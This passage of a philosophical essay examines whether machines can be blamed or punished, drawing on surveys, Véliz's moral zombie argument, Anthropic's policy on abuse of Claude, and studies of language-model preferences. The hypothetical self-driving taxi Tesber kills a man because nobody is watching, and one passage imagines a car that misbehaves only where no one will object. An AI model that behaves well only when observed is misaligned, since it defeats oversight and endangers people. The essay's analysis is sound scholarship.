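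Before giving these ratings, participants who had a machine in their story answered questions about punishing it, on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they didn't think punishment would achieve retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from future offences (−0.75), though they did think the machine could learn from what it had done wrong (0.55). They opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which they would need to pay fines, and giving them physical independence (−0.55), which imprisonment would take away. Lima and colleagues conclude that people's judgments conflict, because they want to punish machines but think punishment would mostly fail, and don't want to make it possible. A further 244 participants, chosen to match the US population, gave similar answers.

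The averages may exaggerate the conflict by combining people who want to punish robots with people who find the idea silly. The average rating of 1.42 is slightly below the middle of the scale, the ratings varied widely, and a significant number of participants wanted no punishment for the machine at all. Participants who expected punishment to deter the machine tended to want more of it (a correlation of 0.34), as did those who expected it to achieve retribution (0.28). But these correlations are modest, and Lima and colleagues report that most participants wanted to punish the machine even though they expected neither.

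Perhaps by "punishment" people meant something like retraining. Lima and colleagues suggest that reform may be the crucial part of what people want. Their data count against this, because participants who believed that the machine could reform were no more likely to want to punish it (the correlation was −0.02). They also suggest that punishing an AI could teach humans that the act was wrong. The experiment didn't test this suggestion, but it fits the theory that blame signals a commitment to norms, which doesn't require the machine to understand or feel anything.

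The experiment gives Danaher good evidence that many people want to punish machines they consider hardly aware of what they do. It is weaker evidence about whether people share Sparrow's view that punishment requires suffering, because it included no question about whether the machine could feel.

### The moral zombie argument

Sparrow requires feeling because he thinks punishment must hurt, whereas Véliz requires it because she thinks something that feels nothing can't understand why hurting people is wrong. If she is right, the bomber was not guilty, whether or not it can be punished. Steve Torrance described a similar position, the organic view, in 2008. On that view, computers are unlikely to be sentient and so will lack the empathy-informed reasoning that a moral agent needs. Torrance thought the position might be wrong but that people who build ethical machines should take it seriously.

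Véliz's argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A moral agent must be answerable for what it does, so it must be able to respond to moral reasons.
2. To respond to a moral reason, an agent must understand why it matters and care about it.
3. Nothing can understand and care in this way without having felt pleasure or pain.
4. Moral zombies feel nothing, and neither do algorithms.
5. Therefore neither moral zombies nor algorithms are moral agents.

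Véliz reaches the first step partly by elimination. People often call machines autonomous because they work without human help, which is also true of a tornado. She goes through eight meanings of "autonomy" that the philosopher Nomy Arpaly distinguishes, and argues that only self-government and responsiveness to reasons are relevant to being a moral agent. To illustrate the second step, she imagines a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy groceries. The person's aching arms are a reason to help, but the robot, she says, is following an instruction and has no desire to relieve them.

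The third step comes from David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. If you ask a moral zombie to stop standing on your foot because it hurts, the zombie steps off, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to your reason if it has never felt pain. On the fourth step, she admits she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, but says she can't prove it of rocks either. She thinks sentience may require a body similar to ours, and leaves the burden of proof with anyone who believes that an algorithm has feelings.

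Véliz also warns that machines will make mistakes if they only follow substitutes for moral reasons. A programmer who wants a machine not to hurt people might tell it never to make them cry, and then have to add an exception for vaccinating children. There will always be another exception that nobody thought of. This is a fair criticism of a machine that works from a list of rules, but a weaker one of a system that has learned from enormous amounts of human writing. It doesn't apply to the zombie, which by definition behaves exactly as we do, so the argument about the zombie depends on the third step.

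### Agents who feel little

Psychopaths seem to be a problem for Véliz. They show little remorse or sympathy, but they can be highly intelligent and talk fluently about right and wrong, and most people blame them when they hurt someone. She replies that psychopaths feel pleasure and pain, and that she claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency, not that it is sufficient. She also cites evidence that the psychopaths who tolerate pain best tend to be the most callous. But she agrees with philosophers who say that psychopaths are not full moral agents, and it is hard to accept that a clever, calculating murderer is less than fully blameworthy because he feels no guilt.

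The few people born unable to feel physical pain can still understand that it is wrong to break someone's arm. They aren't counterexamples to Véliz's view, because they know pleasure and grief, and she thinks some acquaintance with pleasure and suffering is enough for moral understanding. She says you needn't have given birth to sympathise with a woman in labour.

A harder, imaginary case is a woman who no longer feels anything after a brain injury, but remembers her life and reasons as well as before. If she poisoned her neighbour, it would be strange to say that she didn't understand what she had done. Véliz could reply that the woman still remembers what pain was like. But if her knowledge of pain is what matters, we still need an explanation of why she could only have gained it by feeling pain.

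Semler, whose doctoral supervisors included Véliz, treats this as the main challenge. Semler distinguishes knowing what pain feels like from knowing about pain from the outside, which is how we think about other people's pain. An unfeeling agent could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they act and that causing it is bad, and could then work out what it ought to do. Semler also borrows a list of abilities that come with understanding why an act is wrong, including following an explanation, giving one in your own words and reaching the right verdict in similar cases. None of these seems to need feeling.

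Semler also argues that our own experiences can't explain our understanding of why it is wrong to hurt others, because we learn so little from those experiences about what others feel. Someone who has sometimes been sad can't claim on that basis to understand what depression is like. We have no idea what suffering is like for an octopus, but we understand that it is wrong to make one suffer. Véliz could answer that without any experience, we wouldn't know what the word "suffering" meant, however many facts we had learned. Semler's examples don't rule this out, because everyone in them is conscious.

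Semler's own zombie has hurt someone and knows that it did wrong. It can explain why the act was wrong and offers to compensate the victim, but it doesn't know what being hurt feels like. Semler sees no reason why that lack alone should stop us from holding the zombie responsible. Semler thinks psychopaths don't settle the matter, because they may be moral agents who behave badly, or their trouble may be poor self-control rather than a lack of fellow feeling.

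This seems right about knowledge. Sparrow's bomber knew what bombs do to people, and never having felt pain itself would be a poor defence. Caring is a harder case. Semler points out that on the most popular theory of desire, a desire is whatever combines with a belief to produce action, so an agent without feelings could want other people to do well. Kantians would add that we should do our duty whatever we feel. But Véliz means more by caring than having a goal. She thinks that nothing matters to an agent that feels nothing, and a state that merely leads to action might not change that. Even if she is right, it doesn't follow that such an agent is innocent, because we often blame people for not caring.

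Semler admits that the argument is partly speculative, since no unfeeling moral agent exists, and that it won't persuade people who, like Strawson and Shoemaker, give emotions a central place in their theories of responsibility. So someone who starts from our practices, as Strawson does, may have more reason to require feeling than a defender of the property view like Semler. If part of the point of resenting people is to make them feel guilty, resenting the zombie is somewhat futile. Similarly, Semler says that praising the zombie would be out of place if the purpose were to make it happy, although it might still be praiseworthy.

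Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that current AI systems aren't moral agents because they have no mental states, so they can't act intentionally, and because they respond too poorly to moral reasons. Semler adds that even a moral agent could not play certain roles in the moral community if it lacked consciousness.

### Whether blame could hurt a present-day system

Sparrow thinks that if we could punish a machine, we could also treat it unjustly. Véliz assumes in a footnote that every moral agent itself deserves moral consideration. Semler leaves open the possibility of a moral agent that doesn't deserve it, which might be blameworthy even though blame could not harm it. Present-day systems could turn out to be capable of suffering without being moral agents.

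Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has begun to take precautions. In October 2026 it announced that from 12 November its usage policy would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) connects the ban with the company's investigation of whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether they do. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the ban covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose".

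Anthropic's ban on cruelty to Claude still allows most blame. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, notes that the policy exempts ordinary frustration and pushback, so a programmer may still swear at Claude for breaking software. Even angry blame usually has a purpose, such as getting the mistake fixed. The policy seems aimed at people who keep tormenting the model after they have nothing left to complain about.

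Anthropic enforces the ban with a tool, introduced in August 2025, that lets some Claude models end abusive conversations. Roth, in *Claude AI will end ‘persistently harmful or abusive user interactions’*, reported the company's statement that such conversations make Claude show "apparent distress". This is weak evidence of suffering, because a model trained on human writing could produce distressed words whether or not it felt anything. Goa cites Claude Opus 4.6's own estimate that it has a 15 to 20 per cent chance of being conscious, which is weak evidence for the same reason. Goa also cites the researcher Kyle Fish, who put the chance at 15 per cent in 2025.

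Véliz argued in 2021 that if a chess program were a moral agent and objected to its work, it could at least shut itself off in protest. Claude can now do something similar by using the tool to end a conversation. But Anthropic gave it that ability on purpose, so Claude's use of it doesn't show that Claude minds the abuse.

Goa reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, has publicly rejected the idea that AI could be conscious. If he is right, harsh words can't make Claude suffer, although users' complaints might lead its makers to retrain it.

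If there is a real chance that Claude can suffer, that is a reason not to torment it for fun, especially as the user loses almost nothing by stopping. But it is only a weak reason to think Claude deserves blame. Babies and cats can suffer, and nobody thinks that makes them blameworthy. A system that could feel distress but couldn't understand what it had done wrong would be in much the same position as Sparrow's child soldiers, and punishing it would cause undeserved suffering.

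## The robot with bad priorities, and whether indifference is enough for blame

Even if Semler is right that a moral agent needn't feel anything, defenders of the property view still have to say which capacities blame requires and whether any machine has them. Semler thinks no current system qualifies, because none has mental states. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, agree that blame depends on what is going on inside the target, but they argue that one kind of blame requires so little that some current or near-future machines can qualify.

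They mean attributability, which they explain with a variation on Strawson's example of the trodden hand. Abegail steps on your foot because somebody pushed her, so her step expresses nothing about her. Babila steps on it because she wants to hurt you. Her step expresses her cruelty, so it is fitting to think badly of her and disapprove.

### Two taxi drivers

Travis drives a taxi and cares only about profit. He usually obeys the traffic rules because doing so is profitable, but he breaks them when nobody is watching. One night, in a long narrow lane, he sees a man lying in the road. He can't drive around the man, and stopping or turning back would take time. It is dark, his passengers are deep in conversation, and nobody will find out, so he runs the man over.

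Tesber is a self-driving taxi whose main goal on the road is to maximise profit. It has learned the same things about traffic rules as Travis. It detects the man in the lane, registers that nobody is watching, works out that running him over is the most efficient option, and does so.

Most people would call Travis ruthless and blame him. Altehenger and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks Tesber is not to blame must find a relevant difference between the two. The obvious candidate is that Travis really is indifferent to the man, while Tesber is "indifferent" only in the way the weather is.

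To answer this, they use a theory that Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder developed in 2014. On that theory, to care about something is to desire it intrinsically, that is, for its own sake. You are blameworthy for an act if you did it because you intrinsically desire something bad or wrong, or because you lack an intrinsic desire for something good or right. Babila's desire to hurt you is a bad desire, and Travis's indifference is the lack of a good one.

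If Tesber has intrinsic desires at all, it clearly lacks the good ones. It wants profit, not whatever morality requires overall (the greatest happiness, if utilitarianism is true) or any of the more limited things that people have a pro tanto moral reason to do, such as relieving suffering, telling the truth or not killing anyone. If it had wanted not to kill people, it would have stopped. Altehenger and colleagues conclude that its act expressed a lack of good will and that it is blameworthy, whether or not its designers are too.

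Under this theory, a care robot that wanted to relieve suffering could also show good will. A combat drone whose only desire in battle was to kill people, whether or not they were legitimate targets, would show ill will. Sparrow's bomber could be blameworthy for the massacre even if nobody could punish it.

### Whether a taxi can want anything

The claim that a taxi has desires is the one most people will doubt. Altehenger and colleagues go through four theories of desire and argue that three support it.

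On the standard functionalist theory, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about. Tesber has that disposition towards profit, and it doesn't depend on any deeper one. A critic could say that Tesber has no beliefs, because real beliefs affect what one says and Tesber doesn't say anything. But by that standard, babies, most animals and people with severe aphasia would have no beliefs either, and so no desires. A related theory holds that a desire is a state whose function is to cause such behaviour. Evolution and learning give animals' states their functions, and a designer's intentions could do the same for a machine's.

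Arpaly and Schroeder hold a third theory, which explains desire by reward. Suppose Louis is dancing with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. The smile makes a learning signal in his brain more likely, and the signal strengthens the connection between seeing her step and making his own. According to the theory, Louis wants people to smile at him because his learning system responds to smiles this way. Programs that learn by reinforcement work similarly, so a taxi that learned from its profits would want profit.

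The reward theory fits machines less neatly than this suggests. Louis's reward system is part of Louis, but in reinforcement learning, engineers often calculate the reward outside the program that acts, and they may stop doing so when training ends. A taxi that had been trained with profit as its reward and then stopped learning would still drive over the man, but without a working reward system. It would seem to want nothing on the reward theory, while the functionalist would say that it still wants profit.

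According to the fourth theory, desires are dispositions to feel pleasure or displeasure. Altehenger and colleagues reply that nobody knows which physical or functional properties feelings depend on, so we can't rule out that a machine has them. They are right, but on this theory the case for blaming Tesber is no stronger than the case that a taxi can feel pleasure or displeasure.

### Agents that nobody blames

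Even if Tesber has desires, many things with desires are not candidates for blame. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for being an intentional agent. The agent must have states that represent how things are, which work as beliefs. It must have states that represent how it would like things to be, which work as desires or goals. And it must be able to act on its environment to pursue those goals in light of its beliefs. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to get it meets all three conditions.

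Many animals, some robots and, according to List, well-organised companies do too. He thinks that being able to explain what something does by treating it as an agent is good evidence that it is one. Daniel Dennett went further and held that anything we can explain this way is an agent.

The conditions are meant to be easy to meet. A dog that steals a sausage meets them, and so does a toddler who hits her brother to get a toy. List therefore adds conditions that an agent must meet to be fit to be held responsible. It must be able to judge its choices right or wrong and respond to those judgements. It must also have access to the information it needs to make them, and control over what it chooses. A company can meet these conditions if, for example, it has an ethics committee that can stop a project. List sees no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't meet them too, though he wrote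 in 2021 that there was still a big gap between pursuing goals and being a moral agent.

Altehenger and colleagues mention that List reached the same conclusion as they did. But their own example fails his test, because nothing in the story suggests that Tesber can judge anything to be wrong, and they deliberately avoid claiming that machines can make moral judgements. The two views may not really conflict, since List is asking what responsibility requires in a fuller sense than attributability. But in that case Tesber, like the dog, is exempt from the fuller kind of responsibility.

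### Lacking good will

Nobody blames an umbrella for lacking good will. Dogs and toddlers are harder for Altehenger and colleagues to exclude because, unlike umbrellas, they have desires, and they presumably lack the desire to do right. If that were enough for blame, a toddler would be as blameworthy as Travis.

Their answer depends on when the absence of something explains what happened. We can explain a failed harvest by saying that the rains didn't come, but not by saying that no aliens came to make every living thing immortal, although that would have saved the crops too. Arpaly and Schroeder say the difference is that the rain could easily have come, or, in philosophers' terms, that it comes in nearby possible worlds. In the same way, the lack of a desire not to kill explains what Tesber did only if Tesber could easily have had that desire. It could have, because its designers could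 have installed the desire or different training could have produced it. Altehenger and colleagues think the absence of such a sophisticated desire doesn't explain what dogs and toddlers do, because biology prevents them from having it.

This gives the wrong kind of reason for blaming Tesber. Travis might have come to care about other people by thinking about his life, but Tesber would have needed somebody else to build or train it differently. Its makers could easily have done so, which is a reason to blame them, but it is hard to see why it should count against the taxi. And a toddler will normally come to care about not killing people just by growing up, so in one sense she is closer to good will than Tesber is.

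Psychopaths raise another difficulty because, as Altehenger and colleagues point out in a footnote, many prominent theorists think psychopaths can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. If a psychopath's biology rules out caring about others as firmly as a dog's biology does, then his lack of concern explains his behaviour no better than a dog's lack of concern explains what the dog does. Altehenger and colleagues could still blame a psychopath who wants to hurt people, but they would have trouble blaming one who, like Travis, kills someone merely for being in the way.

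Altehenger and colleagues also argue that even if toddlers and some animals turn out to be blameworthy, this is less of a problem than it seems, because they are blameworthy only in the attributability sense. This is somewhat plausible, since people do call a two-year-old selfish for grabbing all the cake. But if a toddler can be blameworthy in this sense, then calling Tesber blameworthy is a much weaker claim than it first appeared.

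### Blame without resentment

The blame that Altehenger and colleagues defend consists of a negative judgement about the agent and an attitude of disapproval. It doesn't include anger or resentment, or imply that the agent deserves punishment or has to justify itself. Learning that Tesber was ruthless therefore doesn't help the relatives of the man in the lane if they want someone to punish.

R. Jay Wallace, who thinks blame requires resentment, indignation or guilt, would say that this isn't blame. But in ordinary speech, people can blame someone without feeling any of these emotions. Altehenger and colleagues adapt an example in which one person thinks a coming strike in France is the fault of greedy lorry drivers, and another thinks it is the fault of stingy managers. We would naturally say that each blames somebody, even if neither is angry. Their account also explains why the criminal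 who admires his partner's crime isn't blaming him, since he doesn't disapprove.

It is less clear how disapproving of Tesber differs from disapproving of a badly designed staircase. One difference is that Tesber detected a man and chose profit, while a staircase doesn't put anything ahead of anyone's safety. It is fairly accurate to say that Tesber's decision gave the man's life less weight than a few minutes' delay. If its sensors had mistaken him for a bin bag, that criticism would be false, and the fault would lie in the sensors. So attributability helps us tell bad priorities from mistakes, which matters when a machine has killed someone.

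However, an engineer who read Tesber's logs could also conclude that its priorities were terrible, and correct them, without thinking ill of the taxi. Blame is supposed to add something to the engineer's view. When we blame Travis, we want him to feel remorse, we wouldn't want him as a friend, and we are indignant on the dead man's behalf. Without these responses, thinking that Tesber is ruthless may not differ much from thinking that it has dangerous settings.

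Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson-King argue that even decision-making algorithms can show too little concern for certain groups, and that resentment and indignation can be appropriate responses. Other philosophers, including Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert, think attributability is the only kind of blameworthiness, so an agent that is blameworthy in this sense is blameworthy in every sense that matters. Altehenger and colleagues admit that their account seems to have implausible results when combined with that view, and their conclusion is plausible largely because it is so modest.

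### A character that someone else designed

Whenever a philosopher names a capacity that robots lack, roboticists can reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, therefore imagine robots that are conscious, have emotions and reflect critically on their own values. They argue that even these robots may not be responsible, because of how they came to have those capacities.

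Their argument relies on a story by Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Beth is equally talented, but after years of reflection she values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he has brainwashers secretly replace her values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life when she thinks about it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are alike in every relevant respect. Hakli and Mäkelä think that programming a robot is more like brainwashing Beth than like the way Ann acquired her values.

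Hakli and Mäkelä accept the objection that genes and upbringing shape people too, but they think the kind of shaping matters. They describe a man whose tyrannical father, a soldier, brings him up to share his values. The son becomes a mercenary, but after a couple of years of killing he begins to have doubts, gives up nearly everything he believed in, and becomes a peace activist. They think a robot couldn't do this. Even a robot that learns needs some goal from its makers, such as a reward to maximise, or it would have no motive to learn anything. It can't get rid of that goal, which guides everything it learns later. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) defend the same argument and add that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partially responsible for what they do together with humans either.

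But something in the mercenary, perhaps a horror of suffering, must have survived his upbringing and turned him against it. People are born with some desires they didn't choose and can't get rid of, such as the desire to avoid pain. Hakli and Mäkelä can't dismiss these on the grounds that nobody designed them, because they say compulsion needn't come from an agent. If starting with a fixed goal deprives robots of autonomy, starting with fixed desires should do the same to us. Altehenger and colleagues argue similarly in a footnote that people become responsible despite being born with desires, so a machine that starts with programmed desires and learns new ones should be able to as well.

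Tesber and the mercenary may still differ. The mercenary had many conflicting desires, so he could use some to criticise others, while Tesber has only one desire when it is on the road. But this is a difference in how their minds work now, and engineers could remove it by building a robot with more varied desires. It doesn't support the claim that a robot's history disqualifies it regardless of its capacities.

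The story of Beth is also persuasive partly because the brainwashers destroyed values she already had. Tesber had no earlier values to lose. To cover such cases, Mele imagines a devil who creates an agent with fixed values already in place, and he counts those values as compelled too. Many people will be less sure about the devil's creature than about Beth.

Altehenger and colleagues reply mainly that an agent's history doesn't matter to attributability. Suppose evil neuroscientists made Travis ruthless. It may be unfair to punish him, but he is still ruthless, and running the man over was still ruthless. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, makes a related point about legal responsibility. Judges don't require a defendant to have controlled the whole process that formed his character, since nobody could meet that requirement. So the objection from history is stronger against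 punishing or resenting a robot than against thinking badly of it.

Learning how Tesber got its character would still change whom most people want to blame. List compares designers to parents, who help shape their children's character but aren't normally responsible for what those children do as adults. The comparison doesn't fit Tesber's makers well, because they built it to want nothing but profit and then put it to work driving a taxi, and few parents do anything similar.

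### What language models want

We know Tesber wants profit because that is part of the story. With a real system, we have to find out what it wants, if anything. The recent research concerns language models, which can at least answer questions about their preferences.

Their answers may not reflect any stable belief or desire, because a model can give inconsistent replies to different users or when someone rephrases the question. List also reports work that points the other way. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue that a system trained only to predict text might develop states that work as beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that language models had learned representations of space and time that stayed much the same when the prompts varied. This is some evidence that the models meet the first of List's conditions for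 intentional agency, but it doesn't show that they want anything.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) reported evidence that AI models have coherent preferences. When choosing between two outcomes, larger models were more decisive and more consistent across different wordings of the same choice. A utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how strongly the agent prefers it, also predicted larger models' choices more accurately. Such research has found some disturbing preferences, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others, which the models' trainers didn't intend. If that ranking is a real desire, it is the sort of bad priority that could make a model blameworthy on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory.

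In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) were not convinced, because being able to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices proves little. They took 100 of the outcomes from the earlier research and wrote six variations of each, three more desirable than the original and three less. They compared all seven versions with 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model really prefers one outcome to another, it shouldn't choose the preferred outcome less often when that outcome gets better.

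OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met this standard in only 41.3% of cases, or 58.6% when it could reason before answering. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, with 54.1% without reasoning and 74.3% with it, so coherence didn't simply increase with size. The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. People can also be blameworthy for acting on muddled priorities. But the less coherent a model's choices are, the harder it is to say that any one of them expresses what the model cares about.

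In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) studied something closer to desire by testing whether models work harder for what they prefer. They first had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or religions. The choices were highly consistent, and the fitted rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of held-back choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. A panel of other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

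Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the prompt urged the models to make a strong effort, their entries won 76.8% of the time against entries written without the urging, so the models could do better work. On the functionalist theory, someone who wants an outcome is disposed to do what will bring it about, and the models showed no such disposition. Still, a conscientious human translator might do equally good work whichever charity received her fee, even if she cared very much which one it was.

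One result does look a little like good will. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, the models seemed to hold back, and their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no sponsor. But Zhou and Ackerman had chosen causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this may be a narrow habit triggered by particular words. Still, the result suggests that the models weren't ignoring what the sponsor would fund.

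So when a language model says something callous, we can't yet infer that it has a lasting indifference like Travis's. The argument about Tesber applies more easily to a system with one measurable goal, because we can change what serves the goal and see whether the behaviour changes. Tesber would presumably have stopped if a passenger had been looking out of the window, which would be good evidence that it cared about profit and not about the man.

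## The self-driving car that endangers pedestrians, and what blaming it would achieve

We may be able to work out whether blaming a machine would do any good even if nobody can be sure what it cares about. Altehenger and Menges, who also worked on the argument about Tesber, take this approach in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (2024) and mostly leave aside whether machines are blameworthy. Their example is a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its customers home quickly over pedestrians' safety. Suppose the car drives through a crossing while a woman is still on it, and she jumps back unhurt and shouts at the car.

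Altehenger and Menges don't commit themselves to a theory of blame. They count open anger, silent resentment and calmly unfriending someone online as forms of it. They assume that the car is an agent in List's minimal sense, with something like beliefs and goals. They rely on the principle that we have a pro tanto reason to blame things of a certain kind if blaming them would still serve enough of blame's valuable functions to have a point. By "functions" they mean only blame's good effects. Other reasons may outweigh this one, so it doesn't follow that anyone should blame the car.

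The paper discusses six functions of blame: retribution, changing behaviour, protest, signalling, managing relationships, and starting a conversation about right and wrong. The last matters most for machines that can talk.

### Retribution and better driving

Retribution would require blame to harm the car. Altehenger and Menges reject retribution as a goal, and they doubt that blame could harm the car anyway. To do so, blame would have to cause it painful experiences, frustrate its desires, set back its interests or make its life worse. The car probably has no experiences, and it is hard to say what its interests or quality of life would be. They are willing to say that the car has desires. But blame frustrates people because they have desires such as wanting others to think well of them, and there is no reason to suppose that the car has desires of this kind.

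They are right about the shouting, but blame can also have consequences. If a regulator hears enough complaints and limits the car's speed, the car will get less of what it wants. So if frustrating a desire is enough to harm something, blame could harm the car whenever it led to a restriction like this.

Altehenger and Menges are more hopeful about changing the car's behaviour, and describe two ways to do it. The car could record when people blame it and alert a human supervisor, who would adjust its priorities if the complaints seemed justified. Or engineers could train it on many examples of blame, so that it could learn from new ones by itself. Altehenger and Menges think the car might even be easier to reform than a person, because once it had learned to behave better it wouldn't give in to temptation, and it needn't respond to blame by blaming somebody else.

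Cogley proposes a mechanism of this kind for military robots and calls it "machine guilt". The robot would represent that it had done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and would use this to revise which actions it treats as acceptable. None of this would have to feel unpleasant. Cogley argues that any robot useful in human company will need something similar, because its designers can't foresee every situation, and people learn what to do in unfamiliar ones partly from other people's criticism.

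It is less clear that the car needs blame to improve. Its cameras record its near misses, and engineers could use the recordings to correct it even if nobody blamed it. They might learn from blame which near misses people find unacceptable, but people also shout at cars for driving too slowly. And a car that learns from shouting might learn to cut across crossings only where nobody is likely to shout, much as Travis broke the rules only when nobody was watching.

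People can learn the wrong lesson from blame too. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) describes a man who has promised to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to watch the end of a match. The friend's resentment gives him a reason to keep future promises, which is to avoid more resentment, but he already had a better reason. We can't observe other people's motives, so we approve of anyone who behaves well and mostly don't ask why. Gogoshin concludes that praising and blaming someone requires only that they can follow moral norms reliably, and that a robot with this capacity would be morally responsible. A robot could be designed with this capacity, which humans usually acquire through the pain of being disapproved of.

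Oddly, on this view, a self-driving car that nearly always drives safely would be responsible for a rare lapse, but one that endangers pedestrians every day would seem to lack the capacity, and so wouldn't be responsible at all. Gogoshin accepts the same conclusion about adults who persistently break moral norms, whom most of us are keenest to blame. Gogoshin also thinks that a robot could be responsible even if it were never appropriate to blame it. Altehenger and Menges, by contrast, think it could make sense to blame a machine that isn't blameworthy.

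### Protest and signals

The woman on the crossing may be protesting, and probably isn't trying to improve the car. According to Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert, blaming a wrongdoer registers that the victim didn't deserve such treatment, even if the wrongdoer isn't listening. People protest against dictators who will never hear of it, and against slaveholders who died long ago. Altehenger and Menges conclude that pedestrians can stand up for their safety against the car whether or not it understands them.

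People sometimes protest to robots. Cogley describes an experiment in which participants had to find seven items in a room, and a robot called Robovie, which the experimenters secretly controlled, judged the result. Everyone found at least seven, but Robovie always insisted they had found five. Many players argued with it, and afterwards 65% held it accountable to some degree, while none would have held a vending machine accountable. But the players could hope to change Robovie's mind, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would protest to something they knew couldn't understand.

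Dictators and slaveholders, unlike the car, could have understood protest. Their conduct also expressed a view about how they were entitled to treat others, and protest rejects that view. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) describes protest theories of blame as treating blame as a challenge to a moral claim implicit in what the wrongdoer did. The car's driving doesn't obviously imply any claim about what pedestrians deserve, but a company that knowingly sells such a car seems to imply one. So the woman has every reason to protest, but perhaps against the company, even if she is shouting at the car.

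The signalling function comes from *Moral torch fishing* (Shoemaker and Vargas 2019). If you angrily tell a colleague that his joke was racist, you also tell the person he joked about that you are on their side, and you show everyone else what sort of person you are. The wrongdoer needn't be there, and in gossip he usually isn't. In the same way, a bystander who shouts at the car shows solidarity with the frightened woman and suggests to other people how he would drive. Altehenger and Menges also imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first. They expect this kind of blame to become more important as machines take over people's jobs, because we will want to reassure each other that we still care about the norms.

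They think blame is a reliable signal because it is nearly automatic and therefore hard to fake. But blame is also informative because it can be risky for the person who expresses it. A colleague you blame may stop speaking to you or complain about you to the boss, but a robot waiter will do neither. A diner who scolds the robot has therefore shown less commitment than one who confronts a racist manager.

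Protest and signalling don't depend on whether the target understands, so it is hard to see why the target has to be an agent. Suppose there is an accident at a junction where drivers can't see people crossing. Someone who curses the junction also stands up for pedestrians and shows concern for them. If these effects gave us a reason to blame the car, they would give us some reason to blame the junction. Altehenger and Menges could reply that only an agent can have objectionable priorities. This limit is sensible, but it depends on what the target is like rather than on the good that blame does.

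### The butler and his replacement

The case for blaming machines as a way to manage relationships starts from Scanlon's theory, in which a relationship consists of the parties' attitudes and dispositions towards each other and has standards for what they can expect. To be a party to a given kind of relationship, something only has to be able to make decisions and to meet the relevant standards regularly and not by accident.

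Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, believes that a great butler takes the utmost care over the staff plan. Altehenger and Menges imagine that his employer, Mr Farraday, finds that Stevens has been careless about it and gives the job to somebody else. Farraday has changed their relationship because Stevens lacked the attitude one can expect of a butler. They then imagine that an AI system replaces Stevens. Its users train it to put the staff plan ahead of other tasks, such as searching the internet for bargains. It works well for a long time but then starts to put the bargains first, and the faulty plans lead to quarrels and unnecessary dismissals. The users decide that they can't rely on it any more and order a new one.

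Altehenger and Menges give the clearest statement of the social view in terms of roles. Sullins also wanted his robot nurse to show that it understood its responsibilities, but they require only that the new butler could meet the standards of the job and didn't. Their argument extends easily to the car, which has taken over the role of a driver and owes pedestrians a driver's care. Passengers can stop using it, and the city can ban it from the streets. Scanlon thinks we can similarly suspend our trust in a ferry company after a fatal accident, for instance by revoking its licence.

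The ferry company is part of their answer to the objection that Stevens is human and his replacement isn't. They add the example of a Greenpeace activist who parachuted into the Munich stadium during a Euro 2020 football match and injured two spectators. A donor who responded by giving Greenpeace less for a while would be revising a relationship with an organisation. They answer the objection that organisations consist of people by pointing to pets. An owner whose dog bites him may want to spend less time with it, and he could feel the same about a toy robot that hurt him.

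Each comparison removes only one of the two differences between Stevens and the machine. A ferry company has staff who can feel ashamed and understand why passengers are angry. A dog has no such understanding, but it has feelings, and its owner may have loved it. The machine presumably has neither understanding nor feelings, and a real relationship may require something like them on the other side.

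Instead of blaming a machine, users may replace it, as customers often do with unreliable tools. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) recorded people's reactions to scenes in which an AI treated someone badly. Many participants wondered why the human hadn't just shut the AI down or switched to an alternative. One said, "I would have actually gone to another model", and another found it strange that anyone would stay and argue.

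Altehenger and Menges can answer that the household is responding to the system's priorities and not just to its bad plans. But if Stevens had made his mistakes because of an illness, Farraday might still have given the job to someone else without holding the mistakes against him. Similarly, the household would replace a system whose bad plans came from a corrupted file just as readily as one that preferred bargains, and it isn't clear that it would hold anything against either. The household might be more reluctant to let the system that preferred bargains manage its accounts, but that could simply be a prediction about what the system would do with them.

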